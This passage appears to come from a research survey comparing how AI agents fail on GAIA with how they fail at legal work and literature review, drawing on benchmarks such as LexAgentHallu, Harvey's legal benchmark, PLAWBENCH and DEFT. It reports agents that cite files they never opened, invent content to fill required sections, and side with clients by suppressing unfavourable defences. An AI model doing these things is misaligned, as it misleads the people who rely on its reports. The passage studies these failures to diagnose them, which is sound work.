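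If a study counts every error, 12 of this run's 22 errors are "misunderstood the user's goal". If it counts only the critical failure, the run adds just one case of "ignored instructions". Counting every error also gives long runs more weight. This run is one of 44 but supplies 22 of the 295 errors in the web domain, or 7.5%.

Even teams that look for a single decisive error may choose different ones. AgentRx's web runs came from Who&When, a 2025 dataset that already named the agent and step responsible for each failure. Barke and colleagues labelled the runs again and arrived at the same step in only 16 of the 44. In one run, Who&When gives step 3 as the failure and AgentRx gives step 33:

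- At step 3, the web agent could not reliably open the documents it needed.
- At steps 13 and 17, it did not download and search a PDF as instructed. The coordinating agent then gave the job to a file agent.
- At step 33, the file agent had saved the PDF in one place but tried to open a file that did not exist in another.

Barke and colleagues argue that the access problem at step 3 was not critical because the agents recovered by handing over the job. They label the wrong file location at step 33 as invented information. On the GAIA list, step 3 is a blocked source and step 33 is closest to an unsupported claim. The two failures also need different remedies, since better web access would not have given the file agent the right location.

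Researchers would have to correct one error and rerun the agent to find out whether that error decided the outcome. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by saving the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correcting the error and letting the run continue. The team did not run these tests because they required too much computing time. Without them, labelling a failure as critical depends on an annotator's judgment about what would have happened if the error had not occurred.

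The idea of a critical failure also suits GAIA better than professional work. A GAIA run has one answer, so one error can be decisive. A legal memo may omit one clause because the agent never opened a contract, and misstate another because the agent applied the wrong law. These errors are independent, so correcting one would still leave the memo defective.

### Separating the domain from the model and harness

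A harness that prevents failures in one model can cause them in another. In Starace's comparison on GAIA, two of the three harnesses had identical tools, so the difference between them comes from how they organise the work. The first has a planner, an actor and a rater, while the second writes a plan once and then carries it out. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 51% of Level 2 questions correctly with the first and 24% with the second (excluding runs spoiled by the provider's software fault). Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the second, answering 86% correctly compared with 75% with the first.

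The harness may also affect which errors become critical. On average at Level 2, agents in a plain loop of reasoning and acting made 22 tool calls per attempt and answered correctly in 38% of the attempts that included a tool error. With a planner, actor and rater, they made about nine calls and answered correctly in 57% of such attempts. The same search error could therefore be harmless in one harness and critical in another. The plain loop also had different web tools, which may have contributed to the difference.

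Faults at a provider can distort a failure mix even more. In the harness with a planner, actor and rater, Opus 4.7 failed 78 of 258 attempts at Level 2, and 43 of those failures came from the software fault. In the plain loop it failed 114 attempts, none of them because of that fault. An annotator who labelled every failure in the first harness would class at least 55% as system failures, for reasons unrelated to GAIA or to the model's abilities.

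The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers more kinds of work than any other study discussed so far that reports its harnesses in detail. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs:

| Domain | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Web | GAIA, AssistantBench, Online Mind2Web |
| Science | CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench, SciCode |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO |
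| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline |

The results are a poor basis for comparing failures on GAIA with failures elsewhere, because the GAIA agents used Hugging Face's Open Deep Research and the agents on the other benchmarks did not. Using the same harness everywhere would isolate the effect of the domain, but it may produce failures that a specialised legal or coding agent would avoid. A general-purpose harness did worse than a specialised one in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

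The choice of model can also distort comparisons between domains. Across the models tested, the rank correlation between scores on GAIA and AssistantBench was 0.72, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Between GAIA and SWE-bench it was only 0.27. These figures are rough because they come from only about a dozen model settings and the harnesses differed. They still suggest that a model chosen for its good GAIA score may be weak at software, so comparing the domains using that model alone could exaggerate the difference between them.

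Kapoor and colleagues avoided the order effect by having a language model check 1,634 traces from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench for several kinds of behaviour separately, so a trace could get more than one label. On both AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks. On each of the three benchmarks, roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. This is some evidence that missed requirements and blocked resources recur in both web and scientific work.

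However, the agents were not at fault for some of the instructions they broke. AssistantBench required agents to return nothing if they could not find an answer, while the harness required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as their answer.

### Checks for a comparison between domains

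A comparison between GAIA and a professional domain needs the following checks. The first four adapt recommendations by Beesetty, and the others address the problems with counting, models and harnesses.

1. Let annotators give a failure several labels, and report how many failures have more than one. If the study needs a single label for each failure, calculate the mix again with the order of the categories reversed.
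2. Have at least two people label a sample from each domain independently, with the same instructions and examples. The same people should label both domains if they have the expertise, and a legal sample also needs a lawyer.
3. Test any LLM judge against those labels, separately for each domain and category, and include the hard cases. When only six of the eleven languages had come back in Beesetty's study, the judge found collapse in 62% of failures and people in 59%. The large gap appeared only with the remaining languages, where models did worse.
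4. Read the tasks behind any large difference to see whether a faulty question, reference answer or instruction caused it.
5. Record all errors, and mark both the first and the critical one. If the difference between domains appears in only one of the three mixes, report that.
6. Run at least two models in at least two harnesses in both domains, and list failures of the provider's software separately. A difference that appears in every combination is more likely to come from the domain.
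7. Compare D with what chance would produce. Pool the runs from both domains, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, calculate D, and repeat this a thousand times. The real D should exceed nearly all of these values. It should also exceed the D between two annotators who labelled the same runs.

Two people who each labelled 100 runs from two domains at AgentRx's pace would need about 147 hours. Legal memos would probably take longer, because the annotator also has to check the law. A developer who only wants to know whether a fix carries over to another domain may save time by testing it there directly, which requires no failure labels.

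## Legal research and document work

Legal researchers have made their own lists of how language models and agents fail at legal work. They did not start from GAIA, so their lists can include failures that the eight GAIA failure modes don't cover.

### Errors of law and errors of process

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of errors, with 27 types. It is a benchmark of 3,414 questions on Chinese law, taken from existing legal benchmarks and recent papers of China's national judicial examination. Nineteen of the error types concern the law, such as an invented statute or a wrong deadline, and eight concern how the agent works, such as a misread tool output. Zhou and colleagues use "hallucinations" more broadly than usual, to cover all 27 types, but their division is very close to the one between content errors and process errors.

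For each question, a language model used the verified answer to write a checklist of possible legal errors, which lawyers then corrected. An LLM judge read the whole trace and gave a separate yes or no for each type of error. A run can therefore have several labels, which avoids the order effect that Beesetty found.

Even the best of the 18 combinations of model and harness made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs. The results for GPT-5.4 are the most useful here, because the model used the same set of legal tools in three harnesses:

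| Harness | Runs with an error of law | Runs with a process error |
|---|---|---|
| LawThinker, which has a separate stage for checking sources | 90.0% | 46.2% |
| Plan-and-Execute, which writes a plan and carries it out | 90.5% | 66.6% |
| ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting | 90.3% | 60.1% |

Changing the harness shifted the rate of process errors by 20 points but the rate of legal errors by only half a point. The legal error rate was near 90%, which leaves little room for differences, but counting the distinct errors per run gives much the same result. On average, GPT-5.4 made 28% to 30% of the possible types of legal error, depending on the harness, and 17% to 26% of the possible types of process error. This suggests that an agent can be better organised, as a developer might make it by bringing over improvements from GAIA, and still get the law wrong about as often as before.

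Only GPT-5.4 benefited from LawThinker, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro made process errors in 62% to 64% of runs in all three harnesses, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B made the most process errors in LawThinker.

### Which legal errors fit the GAIA list

Going by their definitions, 12 of the 27 types have a reasonably clear counterpart among the eight GAIA failure modes:

| GAIA failure mode | Types of error in LexAgentHallu |
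|---|---|
| Wrong source | Tool-call error, such as looking for a court case with a tool that searches statutes |
| Omitted step | Skipping or merging steps |
| Misread evidence | Misusing tool output; quoting out of context; misdescribing or misapplying a real source; citing the wrong paragraph; overlooking a material fact; confusing the parties |
| Unsupported claim | Inventing a source; inventing a fact |
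| Premature commitment | Settling on a conclusion too early |
| Lost thread | Forgetting or misremembering earlier information |
| Blocked source, missed requirement | None of their own |

The other 15 types, 13 of which are errors of law, fit only if the GAIA labels become very vague. These are some of them, with the nearest label:

| Error of law | Example | Nearest GAIA label |
|---|---|---|
| Source hierarchy | The agent lets a local regulation override a higher-ranking statute | Wrong source |
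| Omitted exception | It discusses liability for breach of contract without mentioning force majeure, which can excuse the breach | Omitted step |
| Wrong deadline | It gives the time for a civil appeal as 10 days instead of 15 | Unsupported claim |
| Wrong court | It sends a case to a basic-level court although the sum in dispute is above that court's limit | Unsupported claim |
| Facts matched to the wrong legal element | It states a rule correctly but misjudges which facts satisfy it | Misread evidence |

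These labels would not help a developer choose a fix. Telling an agent to read every page to the end would help if it forgets to scroll down, but not if it has read the whole contract and doesn't know that the law excuses a breach caused by an earthquake.

The last row of the table is less clear-cut. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with apparent agency, a rule that protects someone who deals in good faith with a person who only seems to have authority to act for another. The AI agent recites the rule correctly, then finds good faith even though, in the question, the other party knew there was no authority. A GAIA annotator would probably recognise this misreading of the facts. Cases are harder when the agent gets every fact right but misjudges whether the facts amount to good faith.

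The 15 types could account for far more or far less than half of the errors in actual runs, because the comparison counts types, not how often each one occurs. Matching types by definition is also unreliable, as Li and colleagues found with MAST. The comparison does show that the gaps in the GAIA list are concentrated in legal doctrine and procedure, while the list covers most of the process errors.

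### Right answers with wrong reasons

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often legal agents reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, which they call the Right-Answer-Wrong-Reason rate. It is the share of correctly answered runs that contain at least one error, calculated only on questions with a single correct answer. On average, 68% of the correct runs contained an error of law and 37% a process error.

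The rate of process errors in the legal runs is close to the 36.9% of successful runs in which Wang and colleagues found an error on GAIA and similar benchmarks. The match may be a coincidence, because the two teams defined errors differently. Errors of law were nearly twice as common as process errors in the same legal runs. Their rate also varied much less between systems, from 61% to 78%, compared with 7% to 85% for process errors.

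The 68% is probably too high for ordinary legal questions. To keep the benchmark difficult, the team gave each closed question to six language models, four times each, and kept it only if all 24 answers were wrong. A correct answer to such a question is more likely than usual to be luck.

False alarms by the judge could also inflate the rate. Three lawyers checked 1,395 of its decisions, and the judge agreed with them on 86.9%. If 15 types of legal error could apply to a question and the judge wrongly reported each of them 5% of the time, it would find at least one error in 54% of the runs that contain none (1 − 0.95^15). If false alarms were about equally common for every model, that would also help explain why the rate barely varies between models. False alarms at the assumed 5% can't explain everything, though, because even on simple knowledge questions the judge found about a fifth of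 the possible types of legal error in an average run.

The benchmark also covers only Chinese law. Zhou and colleagues point out that agents working in a common-law country could make errors that are missing from the taxonomy, such as treating persuasive precedent as binding. There is some evidence that models have trouble with legal reasoning in other legal systems too. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 7,537 questions based on law exams from the University of Zurich, in English and German. Models struggled most with open questions that required several steps of structured reasoning and with applying rules to unfamiliar situations. GPT-5 did best on the open questions, with an average score of 70.2. The models answered a prompt directly, so bad searches and misread files can't explain the lost marks.

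### Errors that occur together

Some errors of law tend to appear in the same run. Zhou and colleagues measure this with lift, which compares how often two errors occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

lift = P(both errors) / (P(first error) × P(second error))

Wrong deadlines and recommendations of the wrong kind of appeal or review occurred in the same run 2.82 times as often as they would if the errors were unrelated, a ratio called lift. For example, if 20% of runs had the first error and 10% had the second, 2% would have both if the errors were unrelated, but a lift of 2.82 would raise that to about 5.6%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that both errors come from misunderstanding the procedure. The highest lift they highlight, 7.07, is between confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up competing legal doctrines.

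If two errors share a cause, a developer might remove both with one fix. But lift can also be high because both errors occur only on the same kind of question. For example, an agent can recommend the wrong kind of appeal only when the question involves appeals. If two errors could occur only on the same third of the questions and were unrelated there, their lift over the whole benchmark would be 3. To rule out this explanation, lift would need to be recalculated using only the questions where both errors are possible.

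### Whole legal matters

A more realistic test comes from Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Each imitates an assignment from a law firm partner to a junior lawyer. The agent gets an instruction of about fifty words on average and a folder of documents, some irrelevant. It has to produce a document that a lawyer could review.

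One task closely resembles the contract review described at the start. A client is about to buy a fictional software company for $458 million, and the agent must find the contract clauses that a change of control would trigger. The folder contains eight important contracts and other papers such as an annual report, with nine legal issues planted among them. The rubric has 57 criteria, between four and nine for each issue, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action.

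An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion, whereas GAIA grades only a short final answer. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", because the other two could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, June 2026) reports on 12,510 runs on this benchmark. The study also tested Geng and Liu's own product of the same name, which adds legal reference material, checking tools and written procedures to existing harnesses. The table shows four pairs of runs, each with the same model and underlying harness. Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose harnesses made by OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively.

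| Harness and model | Criteria met | Matters completed | Criteria met with Parthenon | Matters completed with Parthenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 68.2% | 1.1% | 82.0% | 3.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 3.8% | 89.9% | 11.0% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 71.6% | 1.1% | 77.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 11.8% | 90.2% | 12.0% |

Newer models score higher. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard based on 120 unpublished tasks from the same benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon led in November, meeting 96.3% of the criteria and passing 27.1% of the tasks. The harness and judges differ from those of Geng and Liu, so the scores are not directly comparable.

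### What the gap between criteria and matters means

Anyone who misses a few criteria at random will find it hard to meet dozens at once. This could explain the figures without assuming that agents are unusually bad at finishing legal work whose parts they can do or, as Geng and Liu write, that they lack a notion of joint completion.

Suppose that the best agent without Parthenon had an 82.8% chance of meeting each criterion, whatever happened with the others. The median matter has 57 criteria, and its chance of meeting all of them would be:

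0.828^57 ≈ 0.00002

That is one matter in about 47,000. Even if every matter had only 23 criteria, the smallest number in the benchmark, the agent would complete 1.3% of the matters, or about 16 of the 1,251, but it completed 148.

The agent therefore completed far more matters than it would have if its errors were independent, which means its failures are concentrated in certain matters. Some matters are harder than others, and a single mistake can fail several criteria. In the takeover task, for example, an agent that overlooks a contract fails every criterion for the issue in it, so a tally of failed criteria would count that mistake up to nine times.

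Bunching also explains why, with Sonnet 4.6, Parthenon reduced the average number of failed criteria from about ten per matter to about six but raised the number of completed matters only from 148 to 150 (see table). Geng and Liu found that the largest gains came on the matters that the agent had handled worst. A memo that improves from 30 failures to 12 still counts as incomplete.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the grading. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that an agent had met, a flawless memo with 57 criteria would pass 56% of the time (0.99^57). Unsolvable criteria are worse, because a single one makes the whole task impossible to complete. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 of them from the 120 unpublished tasks for the current version. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to complete.

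If Gemini 4 Argon's errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 3.7%, it would complete a task with 57 criteria about 12% of the time, compared with the 27% it achieved. It misses about two criteria in such a task on average. Neither percentage measures whether a lawyer can find those two quickly.

### Why agents miss criteria

Geng and Liu sorted the 15,171 criteria that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex into ten classes:

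| Class | Share of failed criteria | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or entities | 23.1% | The document leaves out a party, exhibit or fact |
| Numbers and dates | 16.5% | An amount, threshold, formula or deadline is missing |
| Use of legal rules | 9.6% | A required rule, clause or legal condition is missing |
| Form of the deliverable | 8.5% | The agent produced the wrong kind of document or left out a section |
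| Coverage | 6.2% | A listed source, issue or clause gets no treatment |
| Materiality | 4.1% | The severity or business impact is missing or misjudged |
| Source grounding | 4.0% | A statement lacks a link to its source |
| Remedial action | 3.4% | The agent spots a risk but proposes no remedy |
| Combining documents | 0.1% | Related documents remain unreconciled |
| Other | 24.5% | The failure fits none of the classes |

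Most of these are omissions, which GAIA's grader seldom penalises. They describe the finished document but not what the agent did to produce it. A fact may be missing from a memo because the agent never opened the file (an omitted step), read the file but forgot the fact (a lost thread), or thought the fact unimportant (an error of legal judgment). Each of these causes needs a different fix.

The published excerpts from traces help a little. In some runs, the agent cited a spreadsheet that it had never opened, which is an omitted step of exactly the kind seen on GAIA. Often, however, the agent opened everything:

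- On a task about a company's loan agreements, it went through all seven documents and searched them for the relevant terms. Its memo still left out the formula for calculating earnings and the caps on certain adjustments.
- On a task about an arbitration award, it read all 11 documents and then summarised the wrong award, with the wrong parties and arbitrators.
- On a task about transfers of personal data, it read all 28 documents and analysed a different decision from the one in question.

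Telling the agent to open every file would not have helped in these cases. The second and third look like misread evidence or premature commitment on a larger scale, because in each, one early mistake about which document mattered spoiled the whole memo.

Geng and Liu call the failures "mechanical", but their method can't fully support that description. A program searched each criterion and the judge's explanation for keywords and assigned the first class that matched, starting with numbers and dates. In one task on merger control, the agent omitted the thresholds for market concentration, and for increases in concentration, at which a merger becomes suspect. These thresholds are a legal rule, but because they are numbers, the program would probably have classed the omission under numbers and dates. The share of legal errors could therefore be well above 9.6%. Nearly a quarter of the failures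 were also classed as "other", and it is unclear how many of those were mistakes of law.

The mix of failures was reportedly stable across all 24 practice areas, with the same five classes leading in each, though the number of failures varied. The mix also changes little between systems. The distance D between GPT-5.5 in Codex and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code is only about 0.05, compared with at least 0.37 between any two domains in AgentRx. For GPT-5.4-mini, D is about 0.15 between Codex and a direct prompt without a harness, mainly because "other" grows from 14% to 27% of the failures.

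This stability across practice areas might mean that agents fail in the same way throughout legal work, but it might equally reflect the rubrics. If a fifth of the criteria in every practice area require a number or a date, an agent that fails criteria at random will have the same share of number and date failures in every area. Comparing each class's share of the failed criteria with its share of all criteria would separate the two explanations. Without that comparison, the finding is better evidence of what Harvey's graders look for than of how agents behave.

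### Which fixes help in legal work

Some of the habits that help on GAIA also seem to help in legal work. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model completed 7.1% of a set of unpublished tasks, so small differences matter. The completion rate was 1.5 points higher on average when the agent checked its draft and then revised it, and 1.2 points lower when it never returned to its draft. The rate was 0.4 points higher when the agent read over 90% of the documents before starting to write. These are only associations, and a stronger model may both revise more and know more law. Still, they are what one would expect if skipping checks hurts performance in legal work as it does on GAIA.

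Geng and Liu found that agents met fewer criteria as the documents grew longer, so they gave the agents a short summary of each document to help them navigate it. The average effect of the summaries was close to zero and slightly negative. The worst results came on tasks that required going through details one by one, where the agent relied on the summary as if it were the original.

Parthenon's effect on each class of failure is more encouraging, and suggests that software around the model can reduce content errors as well as process errors. With GPT-5.5, failures in the form of the document fell from 1.7% to 0.6% of all criteria, as one might expect from a tool that checks for required sections. Failures in the use of legal rules fell almost as steeply, from 2.0% to 0.8%, while missing facts fell less steeply, from 4.7% to 2.7%.

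The reason is probably that Parthenon contains a lot of legal knowledge. It has a catalogue of statutes and cases, rules for 66 kinds of deadline, and procedures that list the legal questions the agent should address in a given kind of document. A developer could not get any of this from GAIA. The gains may also be smaller on new work, because Parthenon has 1,251 such procedures, as many as the benchmark has matters, and selects them by task identifier. Geng and Liu removed facts and rubric wording from the procedures but tested the system on the same matters the procedures were written for.

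### Citations that exist but do not support the claim

Invented court rulings are the best-known error of language models in law, but a real ruling cited for a point it does not support is harder to catch. The same is true of scientific references.

*Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj et al., 2024) separates these two errors in a taxonomy of machine-written legal analysis. The model had to write the next paragraph of a US court document, given the text so far and extracts from the cases to be cited. The category for mismatched citations includes claims that the cited case does not support, citations that do not exist, and errors that arise because the model received the wrong extract. The last is a retrieval failure of a kind also seen on GAIA.

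They also warn against treating every difference from a human-written text as an error. A court might cite three cases together for one point, while the model discusses each in turn, and both versions can be sound.

Hou and colleagues used an automatic detector to estimate that about 80% of the paragraphs written by GPT-4o and the small model Llama 3 8B contained a hallucination. The estimate is rough because they tested the detector on only 20 examples and its definition of a hallucination includes faults of style and citation format. Both models are also now old.

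An agent with access to a legal database should do better, and the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a main reason to use agents instead of models on their own. But looking things up solves only part of the problem. Researchers at Stanford University, led by Varun Magesh, studied legal tools that retrieve documents before they answer. According to Hou and colleagues, the Stanford researchers judged each answer both on whether it was correct and on whether it made valid references to relevant legal documents, so a correct answer could still fail on its references.

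The agents in LexAgentHallu had one tool that returns the exact text of any article of a Chinese statute and another that checks whether an article applies to a set of facts. Even so, every combination of model and harness that had these tools made an error of law in at least 87% of runs. The first tool can show that an article does not exist, but not that a different article has priority or that an exception applies.

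Citing outdated law falls somewhere between the two kinds of citation error, because the statute existed and supported the claim but no longer applies. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on the practical work of Chinese lawyers, found old or repealed statutes in the low-scoring answers of five of the six models examined. GAIA agents rarely need to check whether a source is still valid, because the questions often name the source to use.

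### Clients who ask for the wrong thing

GAIA always gives the agent a sound question to answer, but a client's request may rest on a misunderstanding of the law. PLAWBENCH includes 40 tasks in which the model has to draft a court document from a client's disorganised story that includes unreasonable demands, wrong legal terms and irrelevant details. Shi and colleagues found that models often showed what they call "blind compliance", doing as they were told when they should have objected. They drafted claims for clients who had no right to sue, or addressed claims to the wrong court. DeepSeek and Kimi models were especially prone to this.

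They think most models scored lower on documents for the claimant than on documents for the defendant because the models complied with bad instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, scored 56.5% on the claimant's documents and 68.0% on the defendant's. But the gap is weak evidence of compliance, because the claimant's documents could be harder even for a model that challenged every bad instruction. The claimant's lawyer has to decide whom to sue, where and for what, while the defendant's lawyer can respond to choices already made. The breakdown of errors also records only whether each model made a given kind of error, not how often.

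Blind compliance doesn't fit any of the eight GAIA failure modes. The agent fails by meeting the client's requirements too faithfully rather than by missing one, so its work would pass a GAIA-style checklist of whether it followed every instruction.

Clients also leave things out, and PLAWBENCH has 60 tasks in which the model must find the gaps by asking questions. A client may claim to have been "defrauded" when the facts do not amount to criminal fraud, or hide an unfavourable detail. Each rubric item is an omitted fact that would affect the outcome. The best model, GPT-5.2, earned 79.6% of the available marks. Several models asked questions that strayed from the central issue or did not establish what evidence the client had. MAST records a closely related failure, not asking for clarification, which is absent from the GAIA list. In PLAWBENCH the model does ask, and the difficulty is choosing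 the right questions. That requires legal knowledge, so the general remedy of telling an agent to ask when in doubt would only partly help.

*DLawBench* (2026) extends the picture to American law. It contains 461 consultation cases, 264 Chinese and 197 US, in which the model talks to a client over several turns and writes a memo. Its taxonomy describes a whole family of errors that come from siding with the client too readily:

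- The memo treats the client's own account as an established fact, for example by accepting a job title without checking the records.
- It develops the rules that favour the client and suppresses defences and exceptions.
- The model asks questions that fill out the client's theory, when it should be asking what the other side would say.

The second error would look like an omitted exception in LexAgentHallu. There, the agent does not know about the exception, which better legal research would correct. In the second error, the agent may know about the exception and leave it out because the client would not like it, and better research would not correct that.

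### Privilege, deadlines and interested parties

Some legal failures depend on the consequences of an action, and benchmarks that grade a document can easily miss them. One is the disclosure of privileged material, confidential communications between lawyers and clients that the other side normally has no right to see. Suppose an agent with access to a client's whole file drafts a letter to the opposing lawyers. To make the letter persuasive, it takes a figure from an internal memo on how much the client would accept. The figure is accurate and the source is real. None of the GAIA failure modes applies unless someone had written down that the memo must be kept secret, which a junior lawyer would know without being told.

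GAIA cannot test whether agents disclose secrets, because its agents only read and have nobody to tell. Harvey's benchmark gives agents little more opportunity to disclose one. In the runs by Vals AI, they worked with local files and no internet access, so they could reveal a secret only in the document they were writing. An agent connected to a firm's email would need separate tests.

Deadlines are easier to test, and the tools for checking them show how process errors differ from content errors. One of Parthenon's tools compares every date in a draft with the dates in the source documents and flags those that have no source. It would catch a date that the agent had invented, and many that it had misread, but not a deadline counted from the day the client left the factory when the law counts from the diagnosis, since both dates are in the file. Parthenon's catalogue of deadline rules covers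 that error by recording which event starts each period and whether weekends and holidays count. The date-comparison tool would be just as useful on GAIA, whereas the catalogue is useful only for law.

Many documents in a legal file are written to persuade. The other side's letter may describe a meeting in a way that suits its case, so a careful lawyer reads the description as an opponent's claim. A GAIA agent mostly reads reference pages written by people with no interest in misleading it, so it can do well without questioning them.

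There is little direct evidence on how legal agents handle an opponent's documents, but related work suggests they may do it poorly. Shi and colleagues found that two of the six models wrote case analyses biased towards one party's claims. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied never checked one another's factual claims. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested three models that managed a position in a company's shares, and all three sold everything after a single fake headline. None of 15 published designs for such agents both recorded where information came from and compared it with a second source before acting. Wang and Saxena argue that legal agents have the same gaps.

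"Wrong source" describes this failure better than "unsupported claim", because the agent can point to a document that supports what it wrote. The label is still imperfect, because the agent has to use the opponent's letter, attribute each statement to the person who made it, and look for evidence elsewhere in the file.

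## Literature review and scientific reports

Literature review is closer to GAIA than legal work is, because both tasks require the agent to search public sources for facts. The main difference is that in a literature review the agent writes a long report instead of a short answer. Comparing the two can therefore show whether the form of the output alone changes how agents fail.

### Search and report writing under one taxonomy

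The closest comparison is *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested search agents on 403 short-answer questions, 103 of them from GAIA, and report-writing agents on 100 open-ended research tasks from DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5 then labelled the errors in the agents' traces.

The taxonomy separates tool errors, such as malformed calls and pages that fail to load, from errors of judgment. Yu and colleagues describe the tool errors as common to both kinds of work, but give each kind its own list of judgment errors. A search agent can ignore evidence it has already retrieved, rely on search snippets, stop too early, follow an irrelevant trail or write poor queries. The list for reports has three entries:

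- Neglected contradictions and sourcing bias: the agent overlooks a conflict between sources, or relies too heavily on one it met early.
- Synthesis hallucination: the report contains claims that the retrieved evidence does not support, often to fill a section the task requires.
- Goal drift: the report moves away from the original question or ignores its constraints.

In one case, the agent had to find evidence for or against the idea that an airport with 500,000 passengers a year measurably affects its region. It reported conflicting figures for Rapid City's airport without reconciling them.

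Drift and unsupported claims are also among the eight GAIA failure modes. Only neglected contradictions have no close counterpart on that list.

Yu and colleagues report tool errors only for search runs by the small model MiroThinker-30B, so the study does not establish that these errors are shared. GPT-5 marked 72% of MiroThinker-30B's steps on GAIA as tool errors, yet the model answered 63% of the questions correctly. About three quarters of the errors were searching in the wrong place or using a tool for the wrong job, such as typing a web address into a search engine to open the page. Pages that block automated access caused under 1% of the errors on GAIA but a third of those on BrowseComp.

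The judgment errors are also hard to compare, because no model or harness appears on both sides:

| Work | Model and harness | Runs with no judgment error | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | MiroThinker-30B in MiroFlow | 64 of 103 | Ignoring retrieved evidence and stopping early, 12 runs each |
| GAIA | GPT-5-mini in MiroFlow | 53 of 103 | Stopping early, 41 runs |
| Reports | GPT-5 in open-deep-research | 44 of 100 | Goal drift, 51 runs |
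| Reports | Step-3.5-Flash in step-deep-research | 13 of 100 | Synthesis hallucination, 80 runs |

The distance D between the two models' failures on GAIA is 0.51, although they used the same harness on the same questions. Between the two report systems it is 0.53. Because failures differ this much within each kind of work, a difference between the two kinds is hard to attribute to the form of the output. The judge also gave each search run one label but could give a report several. It could not record that a report writer had stopped searching too early, because that label exists only for search.

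### DEFT, a taxonomy built from research reports

DEFT, short for Deep Research Failure Taxonomy, starts from reports instead of short answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, built it from about 1,000 reports on 100 research tasks, in four steps:

1. Five language models from different developers analysed the agents' work and proposed failure concepts. Their prompts included example concepts from two earlier papers, one of them the MAST paper.
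2. The team merged similar concepts and dropped rare ones, which left 51.
3. Three experts labelled samples and discussed their disagreements over three rounds, ending with 14 categories.
4. The team checked 36 records from two further agents and found no new category.

The last column of the table gives the closest of the eight GAIA failure modes, judging by the descriptions of the categories.

| DEFT category | Share of failures | Closest GAIA failure mode |
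|---|---|---|
| Invented content that looks professional | 19.0% | Unsupported claim |
| Too little outside information | 16.3% | Omitted step |
| Shallow analysis | 11.1% | None |
| Content that departs from the specification | 10.7% | Missed requirement |
| Misunderstood requirements | 10.6% | Missed requirement |
| No cross-check of critical or conflicting facts | 8.7% | Omitted step |
| Rigid plan | 5.6% | Premature commitment |
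| Weak analytical rigour | 4.3% | None |
| Failure to integrate information | 2.9% | None |
| Poor representation of information | 2.9% | None |
| Redundant content | 2.5% | None |
| Poor handling of retrieved information | 2.3% | Misread evidence |
| Disorganised structure | 2.3% | None |
| Narrow scope | 0.9% | None |

About 73% of the failures fall into categories that have a counterpart. The true coverage may be lower, as it was when Li and colleagues checked MAST against actual failures. DEFT also inherited some concepts from MAST, which makes overlap with other general taxonomies more likely.

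Most of the remaining 27% concerns the quality of the analysis or writing, such as shallow or repetitive reports. A GAIA answer is too short to show either fault. Conversely, DEFT has no category for blocked sources. Its label for reports with too little information does not distinguish between a blocked page, a poor query and an early stop.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found good agreement between people and an LLM judge, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for one agent and 0.85 for another. But they measured agreement only for three broad groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation), so the shares of the 14 categories are less certain. They also dropped rare concepts, which may have removed failures that seldom happen but matter a great deal in science.

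### Errors in the full trace of a report

A finished report does not show what the agent found and then ignored. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, therefore checked the plans, searches and intermediate summaries of six research agents as well. They split each trace into single claims and actions, and compared each claim with the documents the agent had retrieved. Their taxonomy has four types:

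| Type | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | No retrieved document supports the claim (fabrication) | 10% to 15% of claims |
| Grounding | The cited document does not support the claim, but another retrieved one does (misattribution) | 7% to 21% of claims |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves relevant evidence and underuses it | Score of 0.10 to 0.48, where 1 is the worst case |
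| Intent | The agent ignores a condition of the request | 4% to 28% of conditions |
| Intent | A planned action departs from the request | 0.4% to 3.9% of actions |
| Propagation | A planned action builds on an earlier fabrication | 0.2% to 1.8% of actions |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, since the researchers chose 75 of the 100 tasks because two other agents had done badly on them. The claim checker was right 87.3% of the time on a standard set of scientific claims, so its error rate is about as large as the fabrication rates measured with it, and small differences between systems mean little. "Fabrication" can also include true statements that the model remembered from training.

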